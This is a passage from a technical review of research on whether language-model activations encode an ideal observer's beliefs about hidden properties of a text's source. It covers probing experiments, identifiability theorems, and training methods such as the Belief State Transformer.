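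Causal states are hard to interpret because they are sets of pasts. The argument about writers holds only if the summary is a belief about some identifiable feature of the source. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of data for which the summary is such a belief.

The simplest case Zhang and colleagues consider is data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The number of heads and the number of flips, together with the initial beliefs, determine the posterior over the bias, so remembering those two counts is enough. For data of this kind, a summary that is sufficient for predicting the next item at every length is also sufficient for predicting the whole future. For a hidden Markov model, it is enough to know the posterior over the state that will produce the next token. The third case is the fixed set of sources described earlier.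 Zhang and colleagues decoded the expected quantities from small trained transformers in all three cases.

These results show that the posterior is sufficient for prediction, but not that it is necessary. If two hidden states lead to the same continuations, a predictor needs only their combined probability. In the example of the reliable and unreliable writers, however, the chance that the next statement is true is $0.60 + 0.35r$, where $r$ is the posterior probability that the writer is reliable. Because $r$ can be calculated from the correct prediction, a perfect predictor of these writers must have the posterior in some form.

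Ordinary text fits none of the three cases exactly, because word order matters and nobody can list the hidden states. In a later version of their work, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sufficient statistic is hard to identify in more realistic settings. They focus instead on the mixture of topics in a document, which they find encoded in large language models. Topic is unusually convenient to study because a statistical model that ignores word order can describe it fairly well. Intent and honesty have no comparably simple standard model.

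Real writers also have many hidden properties at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) work out how many numbers a predictor needs to track them. Five properties with three possible values each have 243 combinations, so a full belief over them takes 242 independent numbers. If the properties stay independent given the text so far, a predictor can track each one separately, using ten numbers in total, without losing any information.

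However, evidence often makes properties dependent on each other. Suppose 10% of writers are ignorant of a subject and 10% are dishonest, independently, and that a writer makes a false statement exactly when at least one of these is true. After one false statement, the probability of each is 53%. A predictor that kept only these two figures and treated them as independent would give a 22% chance that the writer is neither, even though the false statement rules that out. An ideal predictor therefore has to remember how the properties are connected whenever the connection affects later text. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found that small transformers tend to learn separate beliefs first, even when this makes their predictions worse.

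### What the text cannot settle

All these results are based on probabilities of text. If two accounts of how the text was generated give every sequence the same probability, no amount of training on the text can distinguish them. There are always many such accounts. Shai, Marzen and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. For example, we can make two copies of the zero-one-random machine, call one "sincere" and the other "lying", and toss a coin at the start to choose which one runs. The combined machine has six hidden states but gives every sequence the same probability as the original does. However much text an observer reads, their belief about which copy is running stays at 50–50, so a predictor loses no accuracy by ignoring the question.

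The smallest adequate description of a sequence also need not resemble one that a person would think of. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) studies sequences that a single quantum bit can generate but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can. A short vector of ordinary numbers is enough to predict these sequences, but the vector is not a list of probabilities over ordinary hidden states. The trained networks' activations matched this compact description. Any sequence has a hidden Markov model if the number of states may be infinite, so the fact that text can be described this way is not evidence that the states correspond to intentions or beliefs.

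An ideal predictor therefore has to remember only distinctions that change the distribution of text, and these may not match human labels. If a fraudster writes exactly what an honest person would write, from the first word to the last, both belong in the same causal states. A flatterer and a fraudster may both be lying, but an ideal predictor separates them because their texts continue in different ways. The theory does not require it to record what they have in common. A shared category of "lying" might help a real network learn from less data or save capacity, but the theorems cover only predictors that are already perfect, not how networks learn.

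The same problem is sharper for truth, because a model might equally well track what people would say is true. What people write depends directly on what they believe, and on the facts only as far as the facts reach them. For centuries, physicians blamed malaria on bad air. In a collection of their essays, what physicians say causes malaria would predict the next sentence better than the actual cause. If, once the writers' beliefs are known, the facts make no further difference to the text, then the correct prediction doesn't depend on the facts, just as it doesn't depend on any property whose values all lead to the same continuation.

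Facts sometimes get into text by other routes. Case notes record whether patients recovered or died, whatever their doctors believed, and a newspaper may print a confident forecast one week and the result the next. A model can predict such documents better if it distinguishes what is true from what people believe. How much this helps depends on how often the two differ in the training text, and on whether the text before the outcome contains enough evidence to tell them apart.

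## What trained networks encode when the hidden variable is known

The theorems about causal states and belief states do not establish what real networks encode, so researchers test this by training networks on data with a hidden variable they control. They calculate what an ideal observer would infer about the variable from each text, then check whether the network's activations contain that inference. This works best with artificial sequences, because nobody can write down the full process that generates ordinary text. In the experiments closest to real language, the correct inference is therefore least certain.

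### From labels to probabilities

Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, with its three types of author, was an early experiment of this kind. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a state of 512 numbers. Andreas read the author's type from that state and also had the network generate new articles. A perfect copy of the source would produce articles that fit each type of author about a third of the time. The network came close, with 31% of its articles fitting a type-A author, 33% a type-B author, and 36% only the author who believes everything.

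However, the probe only had to identify the author's type. Under the assumptions used to calculate the 98% ceiling, an ideal observer is at least 97% sure of the type after five propositions, so the probe's success at that point is little evidence of how the network represents uncertainty.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths trained three-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and 64 tokens. A linear probe on the activations recovered the posterior, meaning the probabilities of each possible next hidden state, with 90.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 59.8% when they probed the same activations for the next state given by the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely sequence of hidden states. This gap overstates how much better the network encodes the posterior, because the algorithm uses the next token, which the network had not yet read. After the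 network read that token, the probe recovered the algorithm's state with 80.8% accuracy and the updated posterior with 86.5%. Accuracy on the old posterior dropped to 66.6%, which suggests that the network largely replaces its earlier estimate.

A separate experiment tested whether the networks were just storing the input. The sequences were numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. From the activations at the tenth number, a probe could read the mean and spread of the first ten numbers well, but could recover the first nine numbers themselves only roughly.

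Shai, Marzen and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using a process called Mess3 whose belief states form an intricate pattern. Mess3 has three hidden states and emits three letters. It tends to stay in its current state, and each state favours one letter. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Each new letter updates the belief, and each letter's update shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. After many letters, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, with copies nested inside copies.

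After training a transformer on these sequences, the researchers fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities. Plotted in the triangle, the regression's output closely resembled the fractal. A regression with 64 inputs might fit a pattern that the network did not learn, so they ran several controls. The regression's error fell as the network trained. A regression fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

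Mess3 cannot distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction, because the probabilities of the three letters determine the belief. The researchers therefore also used the process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. The researchers measured how far apart these states were in the regression's output. These distances matched the distances between the true beliefs well, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-token predictions poorly, with an R² of 0.31. The close match with the true beliefs mainly confirms that the fit succeeded, since the regression was fitted to them, but the poor match with next-token predictions shows that those predictions alone cannot explain the result.

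The regression succeeded only with the combined activations of all the layers. The final layer alone did not contain the full geometry, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next-token probabilities and can drop everything else. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), attention builds the full geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs.

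A regression can show that activations contain a belief, but not that the predictions depend on it. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested for this dependence in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), using recurrent networks trained on a process with two independent hidden variables. They took pairs of sequences that differed only in the evidence about one variable, and swapped the part of the network's state that encoded that variable. The network's later predictions changed as much as an ideal observer's would have after the same swap.

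### Several hidden variables at once

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues imitated text with many hidden properties by running five hidden processes in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were processes that a single quantum bit can generate. At each step, they merged the five outputs into one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the transformer's data labeled a token as having five parts.

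The network could have learned the full belief, which takes 242 numbers, or five separate beliefs, which take ten in total. To find out which it had learned, the researchers counted the dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations. By this measure, the full belief should need 135 dimensions and the separate beliefs 10. The count fell from about 100 to 11 during training. Each of the five beliefs occupied roughly two dimensions, almost at right angles to the others. A network with a residual stream of 480 numbers, more than enough for the full belief, gave similar results, so a shortage of space does not explain why the network learned separate beliefs.

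A further experiment replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer who cannot tell which tokens are noise has to track how the five processes are connected, so keeping a separate belief about each process becomes inaccurate. At every noise level, the activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Under heavy noise, they later expanded again and the predictions improved. With 20% of tokens replaced, the activations stayed close to representing each process separately.

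These results give hope of finding intent or honesty as a separate part of a network's activations, but the design made separation easy because every token contained a symbol from every process. The network's embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, had already split the tokens into their parts before the network used any context. English words do not have separate components for the writer's topic and honesty. For each process, the probabilities of the next symbol also determined the belief, so the experiment has the same weakness as Mess3.

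All five processes ran throughout every sequence, whereas a document usually has one author from beginning to end. The LessWrong post *the geometry of nonergodic composition* covers data in which each sequence comes from one of several known sources, so an observer has to infer both the source and its current state. The post reports that a transformer trained on such data builds the geometry the theory predicts.

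### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

In all these experiments, the hidden variables governed the whole artificial language. In real text, a hidden property is only one of many influences on the next word, along with grammar and topic. To test a case closer to real text, Jerpelea had an existing language model write the text and added one hidden variable to it.

Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, wrote the text. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any token. He chose eight features that were unrelated to each other and hard to spot in the text. At each token, he steered Gemma by adding the direction for one of these features to its activations, which slightly changed the probabilities of the next token.

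A hidden state with eight possible values, arranged in a ring, determined which feature to use. At each token, the state had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it lasted 20 tokens on average. The resulting documents were in rambling but recognisable English. One excerpt is about a video game's survival mode.

Language models normally store their calculations about earlier tokens and reuse them, but here the stored numbers would have contained traces of earlier steering. Jerpelea therefore had Gemma recalculate them from the plain text at every step, so each new token depended only on the visible text and the current hidden state. An ideal observer can then calculate the exact posterior. At each token, it works out the probability Gemma would have given that token under each of the eight states, then applies the update rule. It identifies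 the right state 76.2% of the time, which is the Bayes ceiling, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The ceiling is well below 100% because each token supplies only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, or roughly 1 to 2 nats over an average stay in one state. Telling eight equally likely states apart takes 2.08 nats, so the state often changes before the text has supplied enough evidence to identify it. If the per-token figure is a mutual information, it is also the amount by which knowing the state would reduce a predictor's average loss per token, because mutual information is symmetric. A predictor that has to infer the state gets a smaller reduction.

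Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on their text alone. He then used 4,000 new documents to fit a linear regression to predict the ideal observer's posterior from the model's activations, and tested it on another 1,000. In the best layer, the regression reached an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most probable was the true one 57.7% of the time, about three-quarters of the ceiling.

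He trained two more models as controls. One was trained on text that Gemma wrote without steering. The other was trained on text steered with the same eight features and the same average stay in each state, but in which the state could jump to any of the other seven. He tested all three models on the ring documents.

| Model's training text | R² with the ideal posterior | Names the true state | Rank of the true ring order |
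|---|---|---|---|
| Steered, state moves to a neighbour | 0.49 | 57.7% | 1st of 2,520 |
| Steered, state jumps anywhere | 0.41 | 52% | near the middle |
| Not steered | low | above chance | near the middle |

Even the model trained on unsteered text encoded some information about the state, because the eight features also occur in ordinary text. Some of what a probe finds can therefore come from features that a model learned for other reasons.

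Comparing the two steered models is more informative. The second had no chance to learn about the ring, yet its R² was only 0.08 lower, so most of the score seems to come from recognising which feature has recently been active. Jerpelea attributes the difference to the first model having learned the order of the states. To check this, he looked only at the part of each document before the state first changed, where knowing the order should not help. The two models' scores there were indistinguishable, as they should be if he is right.

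He also asked whether the model arranges the eight states in a ring. For each state, he averaged the activations over all the tokens produced in that state. In layers 9 to 11, a plot of the eight averages showed a ring in the right order. He recognised that this could be an artefact, because just after a change the activations may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. This alone would pull neighbouring averages together.

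When he used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the plot. With a more targeted search, he still found a plane in which the eight averages lay roughly on a circle in the right order, and this pattern accounted for 38% of the variation between them. The average figure across all 2,520 possible orders must be two-sevenths, or 29%, so the ring is faint. But no other order fitted better, and the true order did not stand out in the two control models.

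The experiment shows that a network can pick up a weak hidden variable from English-like text without labels. It does not show that the model's predictions depend on what the regression found, because Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations. It also covers only one ring, one set of eight features and one writer. The planted variable is easier to learn than a property such as honesty, because it affects every token and the training text contains about five million separate stays in its states. A writer's dishonesty may affect only a few words in a small share of documents.

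### Hidden variables in prompts to pretrained models

Researchers cannot set the hidden variables in the ordinary text that large language models were trained on, but they can set them in text the models read afterwards. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) did this with topics, using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that treats a document as words drawn from a blend of topics, such as 70% sport and 30% politics. It found that language models encode this blend for both artificial documents, where the researchers had set it, and natural ones, where the blend was only the statistical model's estimate. Topic is also an easy case because it affects so many of the words.

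Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context*, extended the belief-state experiments to pretrained models. They gave open language models a stream of tokens from an unfamiliar hidden Markov model. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the activations came to contain the belief geometry of the new process, including distinctions that do not affect the next token, and the models used this geometry in their predictions. Each small network in the other experiments had been trained on one process, but these models' parameters stayed fixed, so they must have a more general ability to infer the hidden state of an unfamiliar source while reading.

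Li and colleagues tested how post-training affects this ability by repeating the procedure on three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with up to 4 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The best R² for the belief state changed by at most 0.05. For the part that does not affect the next token, it changed by at most 0.06, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model.

Their experiments on small transformers suggest some caution about what this means for a chatbot, because post-training can leave a hidden property readable in a model's activations while its answers largely stop depending on it. They took networks that had learned to predict sequences with two hidden variables and trained them further to give answers that depended on only one. After supervised training on example answers, a probe could still read the part of the unneeded variable that affects the next token,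 at 98% of its original score, but the answers responded to that variable only 15% as much as before. The information disappeared almost completely only under 50,000 steps of training with strong weight decay, which constantly shrinks a network's parameters, and only if neither the reward nor next-token prediction depended on it.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a hidden variable that can take any value in a range. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve. The researchers then trained probes to tell apart nine means of the curve, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes' accuracy rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last, compared with 11% for random guessing.

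The activations for different means lay along a curve, so a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked on nearby values but got worse further away. When the researchers steered the model's output from a mean of 300 to 500 by moving the activations straight towards those for 700, the mean reached 500 but the spread became much too large. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread close to the correct value. The researchers made these changes in the last layer, immediately before the output, so the experiment is better evidence about the shape of the representation than about whether earlier layers use it.

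After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer's estimate of the mean is accurate to within about 10. The probes therefore mostly show that the model encodes an estimate of the mean, and provide weaker evidence about whether it also encodes how uncertain that estimate is.

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the source partway through, from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to 700. Their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one bell curve would adapt far more slowly, and would still predict a mean of 392 after 300 numbers from the new source. The researchers conclude that the model does not behave like this observer. It may still be doing something close to Bayesian inference, but starting from the assumption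 that sources sometimes change. That would be a sensible assumption for a model trained on real documents, and the model adapted faster when the source switched back and forth repeatedly.

### Searching for hidden variables in real text

All these tests of pretrained models look for a variable the researchers chose in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text, without deciding beforehand what they would be about. The possible beliefs over three states form a triangle, and those over four form a tetrahedron, so the method looks for groups of features that together form such shapes. Levinson first tried it on a small transformer trained on five known processes, and it found all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

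In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidate groups. As a control, Levinson also sorted features into groups at random and kept the three that passed the same screening. A triangle can appear just because different features respond to different kinds of text. To rule this out, he tested whether position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates and none of the three random groups passed this test.

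The second test was an intervention. Levinson pushed the activations towards one corner of a shape, had Gemma continue the text, and used another language model to judge whether the continuation matched a description of that corner. Five groups had passed the first test, but Levinson ran the second on only one of them, which passed. The corners of the other four did not have clear enough descriptions.

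In the group that passed both tests, the corners of the triangle seem to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. Its steering score of 0.42 was the highest, though one of the random groups reached 0.36. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in text that Levinson had not steered. The group also passed the first test only near the corners. In the middle, where a belief is uncertain and a real belief state should be most useful, the group's position predicted the next token less well than the best single feature did.

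Grammatical person is also only mildly hidden, since pronouns often reveal it. Levinson's tentative labels for the other groups include formality, sentence complexity, and a word's grammatical role. None of the 13 concerns the writer's intent or honesty.

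## What a low loss fixes about the encoding and what it leaves open

The small networks in these experiments learned to encode roughly what an ideal observer would believe about the source of a text. Their low loss may not have required this, since other networks might predict equally well without encoding the same beliefs. Mathematics can settle part of the question, starting with the last step of the calculation, which nearly all language models share.

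### What the output layer fixes

A language model stores a vector of weights, $g(y)$, for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. Let $f(x)$ be the model's final activations after it has read the text $x$. To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

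The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the final activations, so the difference in log probability between two tokens is always linearly decodable from those activations. For example, suppose $f(x)$ is (2, 1) and the weights are (1, 0) for "king" and (0, 1) for "queen". The scores are then 2 and 1, so "king" is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as "queen".

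Now suppose that two models have final activations of the same dimension and give exactly the same probabilities after every text. Each pair of tokens then gives a linear equation relating the two models' final activations. If the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ within each model span the whole space, we can solve these equations to write each model's final activations as a linear function of the other's. A linear probe can then read the same properties from either model's final activations, with different weights for each.

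*I Predict Therefore I Am* calls this requirement on the output weights the diversity condition, and notes that Roeder, Marconato and their colleagues used it in earlier work on what a model's predictions determine about its representations. The condition is easy to meet because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the final vector has entries. If the differences do not span the whole space, the equations fix only the part of the activations that lies in the span of the differences.

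The argument requires the model's probabilities to be exactly correct, but a low loss guarantees only that they are close on average. If the correct probability of a token is one in a million and a model gives it one in ten thousand, the error adds less than 0.0001 nats to the expected loss but raises the token's log probability by 4.6. Since the final activations are linear in log probabilities, two models with almost the same loss can have considerably different final activations.

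Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a bound that is similarly weak for rare tokens. It relates the distance between two tokens' output vectors to how much the tokens' contexts differ, with an error of up to $\sqrt{\epsilon/p}$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's prediction error and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the error can reach 0.32 when the rarer token makes up 1% of the text and 3.2 when it makes up 0.01%. The measure of difference between contexts is always far below 3.2, so the bound is useless in the second case.

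### From token probabilities to hidden concepts

These results are about token probabilities, and extending them to hidden properties takes further assumptions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* assumes that the context $x$ affects the next token $y$ only through hidden concepts $c$. Each token's probability is then a sum of the posteriors $p(c \mid x)$, weighted by $p(y \mid c)$. The final activations are linear in the logarithms of the token probabilities, but because each probability is a sum, this doesn't by itself make the activations linear in the logarithms of the posteriors.

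The paper gets around this with Bayes' rule, which gives $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)\,/\,p(c \mid x, y)$ for any possible value of $c$. Taking logarithms, averaging over $c$ with weights $p(c \mid y)$, and subtracting the same expression for $y_0$ gives

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = \sum_c \big[p(c \mid y)-p(c \mid y_0)\big]\log p(c \mid x) + \text{constant} - \text{remainder}$$

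The sum is a weighted sum of log posteriors, and the constant does not depend on the text. The remainder contains the terms in $\log p(c \mid x, y)$, which describe what an observer would believe after also seeing the next token. If the remainder is small enough to ignore, solving for the activations gives the paper's main result:

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c \mid x)\big] + b$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. In plain words, the result needs these conditions:

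- The concepts have discrete values and account for all of the context's influence on the next token.
- The model's predictions are exactly right.
- The output weights meet the diversity condition.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about any of the concepts.
- Swapping one next token for another barely changes what an observer believes about the concepts.

The last two conditions make the remainder small, but the last one also makes the signal small. By Bayes' rule, swapping one token for another changes an observer's beliefs only to the extent that the tokens' relative probabilities depend on the concepts. If the swap barely changes the beliefs about any value of the concepts, the relative probabilities barely depend on the concepts either. The left-hand side of the equation and the weighted sum of log posteriors then hardly vary from text to text, so the remainder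 may be as large as the signal even though it is small in absolute terms.

A word's probability can depend strongly on the concept. For example, if the next word can only be A or B, honest writers might use A 90% of the time and deceptive writers 10% of the time. Because there are only two words, the output layer fixes a single number, the log-odds of A.

| Posterior of "honest" | Log-odds of "honest" | Probability of A | Log-odds of A |
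|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82.0% | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 89.9% | 2.19 |

The log-odds of A follow the log-odds of honesty fairly well up to about 90%, then level off because even a writer who is certainly honest uses B 10% of the time. The linear relation therefore breaks down where the text leaves little doubt about the writer. A higher posterior still means higher log-odds of A, so a probe with the right threshold could classify writers as accurately as an ideal observer, but it couldn't recover how certain that observer would be.

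A word that only deceptive writers use would restore the missing part. The word's probability is proportional to the posterior probability of deception, so its log probability is the log posterior plus a constant. Topics often have words nearly exclusive to them, but deception probably has few such words.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* also tests the theory. In simulations with binary concepts, a linear classifier read the concepts more accurately when the data contained more observed variables for the same number of concepts, as the theory predicts. The paper also tests models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families on 27 concepts, using pairs that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. For each concept, it compares the average difference in activations between the two sides of the pairs with the weights of a classifier trained to separate them. Each classifier's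 weights aligned much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with those for other concepts.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs, and a classifier that separates two groups tends to line up with the difference between them. Words such as "king" and "queen" also make the concept obvious, so the test doesn't cover properties that the text leaves uncertain.

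Even if the approximation were perfect, some posteriors could not be recovered from the activations. The formula has one log posterior for each combination of concept values, and 27 two-valued concepts have about 134 million combinations. A final vector with a few thousand entries cannot hold that many independent numbers, so different posteriors can produce the same activations. The abstract on the ICLR 2026 website calls the transformation "invertible", while the full paper says only that it is linear.

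### When the context leaves doubt

A follow-up paper, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), replaces the combinations with a separate posterior for each concept, so 27 two-valued concepts need only 54 numbers. This requires the stronger condition that the context alone leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept. The paper presents this condition as a mild relaxation of a standard assumption in the field, that the text determines the concepts exactly.

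The condition is reasonable for the language of a text or the tense of its verbs, which a reader can usually identify within a sentence. Intent and deception often don't meet it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a speaker's intent as an example of a concept that may not be evident from a sentence. In the earlier example of reliable and unreliable writers, reading one false statement reduces the uncertainty about the writer only from 0.88 to 0.77 bits. A long document may eventually reveal which kind of writer produced it, but not if a skilled deceiver writes just as an honest person would.

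Where the condition fails, a network may still encode the posterior, but this theorem doesn't imply that it will. The networks trained on Mess3 encoded very uncertain beliefs, and the regression used to find them predicted probabilities, not their logarithms. Between about 20% and 80%, a probability is nearly a linear function of its log-odds, so it is hard to tell from experiments in that range which of the two a network encodes.

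The activations mix concepts together, and separating them is also a problem. Liu, Gao and colleagues point out that many different sets of concepts could produce the same activations, especially if there are more concepts than entries in the vector. They narrow the choice by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one text. A probe avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the concept and supplies the labels, but the model's low loss does not establish that "deceptive" is one of the natural parts of its activations.

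Wang splits a linear probe's extra error over the best possible classifier into two parts. One comes from having too few labelled examples. The other comes from pre-training and depends on how closely a weighted sum of activations can approximate the evidence for each class. Accurate prediction limits this second part only if the classes and the prediction task meet what Wang calls compatibility conditions.

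Some such condition is necessary, as an extreme case shows. If honest and deceptive texts lead to the same next-token probabilities at some point, a model can predict perfectly there with identical final activations for both. A probe on those activations would then do no better than guessing, even if a careful reader could use the earlier words to tell the texts apart.

### Same predictions, different activations

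Two networks can encode the same information with different activations and weights. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* proves this for the final vector. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $G$ and multiply the output weights by its inverse, every score stays the same. In the "king" example, stretching the activations from (2, 1) to (200, 1) and shrinking the weights for "king" from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0) leaves the score at 2.

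A change of coordinates never makes a linearly decodable property undecodable, because a probe can adjust its weights to compensate. It does change distances, angles and how much of the variation in the activations each property accounts for. Two networks could therefore make identical predictions even if a property accounts for most of the variation in one and very little in the other. Weight decay and the random starting point make training favour some coordinates over others, but the predictions alone do not determine the shape that a researcher sees in a plot of activations.

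The activations may also contain information that the output layer doesn't use. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* describes a vector with a useful part, which holds everything needed to predict the next token, and an idle part, which drifts at random. The output weights for the idle part are zero, so the predictions are perfect whatever that part contains. The drift matters only if the model runs several internal steps without producing a token, as some newer reasoning systems do. In the paper's example, the expected squared error after eight such steps is eight times the error after one.

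The diversity condition rules out such an idle part in the final vector. If the output weights cover every direction, any change in the final activations alters the probability of some token. Large models probably meet the condition, so all or nearly all directions in their final vector should affect the output, though many may have very little effect. The condition doesn't restrict earlier layers, because later layers can discard anything the earlier ones contain.

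A perfect predictor does not have to contain a linearly decodable belief. We can prove this by designing a transformer for the random-random-XOR process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. An observer has to work out where each group of three begins.

Suppose an engineer sets the weights by hand for texts of up to ten tokens. Attention copies each earlier token into its own slot in the residual stream, as +1 or −1. A feed-forward layer, the other main component of a transformer, then acts as a lookup table with one neuron for each of the 2,046 possible texts. It writes the correct score for the next token into another slot. The loss can be as close to the ideal as the engineer likes, and the residual stream contains only the text, the position and the answer.

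No weighted sum of these numbers reveals the ideal observer's belief about where the machine is in its three-step cycle. To see why, suppose we change the tokens of any text in the repeating pattern flip, flip, keep. Any three neighbouring tokens contain exactly two flips, so the change doesn't affect whether a group follows the rule. The new text is therefore exactly as likely as the old one and leads to the same belief about the cycle.

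We can flip any token by starting the pattern at a different point, so no single token correlates with the belief. We can also choose a starting point that flips just one of the last two tokens. This reverses the network's answer without changing the belief, so the answer doesn't correlate with the belief either. A regression on the residual stream could do no better than always give each point in the cycle a probability of one third.

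The information is still in the network, because a more complicated probe could calculate the belief from the copied text. A linear probe on the lookup table's neurons would also succeed, but only because a probe can fit anything when each text has its own neuron. The table doubles in size with each extra token, so training is unlikely to produce one for long texts. Still, the example shows that an ideal loss doesn't require a linear belief state in the residual stream.

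### Looking back instead of remembering

The hand-built network works because a transformer can use attention to look up the relevant words once a distinction matters, so it does not have to carry everything forward in one vector as a recurrent network does.

Hu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define a belief state as a vector from which some procedure can generate the rest of the text with the right probabilities. They then prove that an ideal next-token predictor can have a final vector that is not a belief state, using the earlier example in which the only texts are "ACA" and "BCB". Their predictor produces these vectors:

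| Text so far | Final vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The total loss is one bit, which comes from the unpredictable first letter, and no predictor can do better. Yet one cannot tell from the vector (−1, 1) whether the text will end in A or B. The theorem applies only to the vector that enters the output layer.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead does not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues give another example, with four equally likely texts, "DAA", "DBB", "SAB" and "SBA". The next two letters are the same after D and different after S, but in both cases each letter on its own is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts the two letters separately can therefore produce the same vector after D and S and still have the lowest possible loss. A property of a writer that affects only how later statements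 fit together, such as whether two answers will agree, could be missing from the vector for the same reason.

Their solution, the Belief State Transformer, has a second network that reads the text backwards from the end. Given the beginning and the end of a text, the model must predict both the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. Hu and colleagues prove that if it does this perfectly, the vector for the beginning is a belief state. The model could use that vector to generate the last token of the text, then the one before it, and so on back to the beginning. At each step, the vector is the only source of information about how the text began, so it must contain everything about the beginning that matters for the rest of the text.

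They also tested the model on a puzzle that models trained in the ordinary way do badly on. Several paths lead out from a central point. The model sees a shuffled list of their links, followed by the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. After the first step, the rest are easy because only one link leads onwards. Standard transformers quickly learned to follow links but chose the first step at random, so with five paths they found the right one about a fifth of the time.

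This failure differs from the "ACA" example, where the predictor already has the lowest possible loss. In the puzzle, a better predictor exists, but training doesn't find it. Hu and colleagues prove that learning the correct first step is then at least as hard as learning whether a long string of bits has an even or odd sum, which gradient-based training is known to struggle with. The Belief State Transformer solved all three versions they tried, with up to five paths or up to 20 points per path. It went back to guessing when they removed either the backward network or the task of predicting the previous token.

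### A loss that does force a summary

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and colleagues get a similar guarantee with less compute. They train a small network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next final vector from the current one and the next token. They add the small network's prediction error to the ordinary next-token loss.

If both predictions are perfect, the final vector must be a belief state, by essentially the same argument as in Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem. Here the loss, rather than the network's design, ensures that the current vector and the next token together determine the next vector.

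The "ACA" example shows how the extra loss works. Given the vector (−1, 1) and the letter C, the extra network would have to predict (1, −1) if the text began with A and (1, 1) if it began with B. It cannot predict both from the same input, so the transformer can lower the loss only by giving A and B different vectors.

The extra loss would not be enough by itself. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* points out that a transformer could make its next vector perfectly predictable by producing the same vector after every text, but that vector would be useless for predicting words.

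Teoh and colleagues compared their method with standard training on several tasks. In one, models learned from random taxi routes through Manhattan, and in another, Countdown, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers also trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text.

| Measure | Standard training | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
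| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same junction | 65% | 71% |
| Effective dimensions of the final vector (taxi routes) | 160 | 53 |
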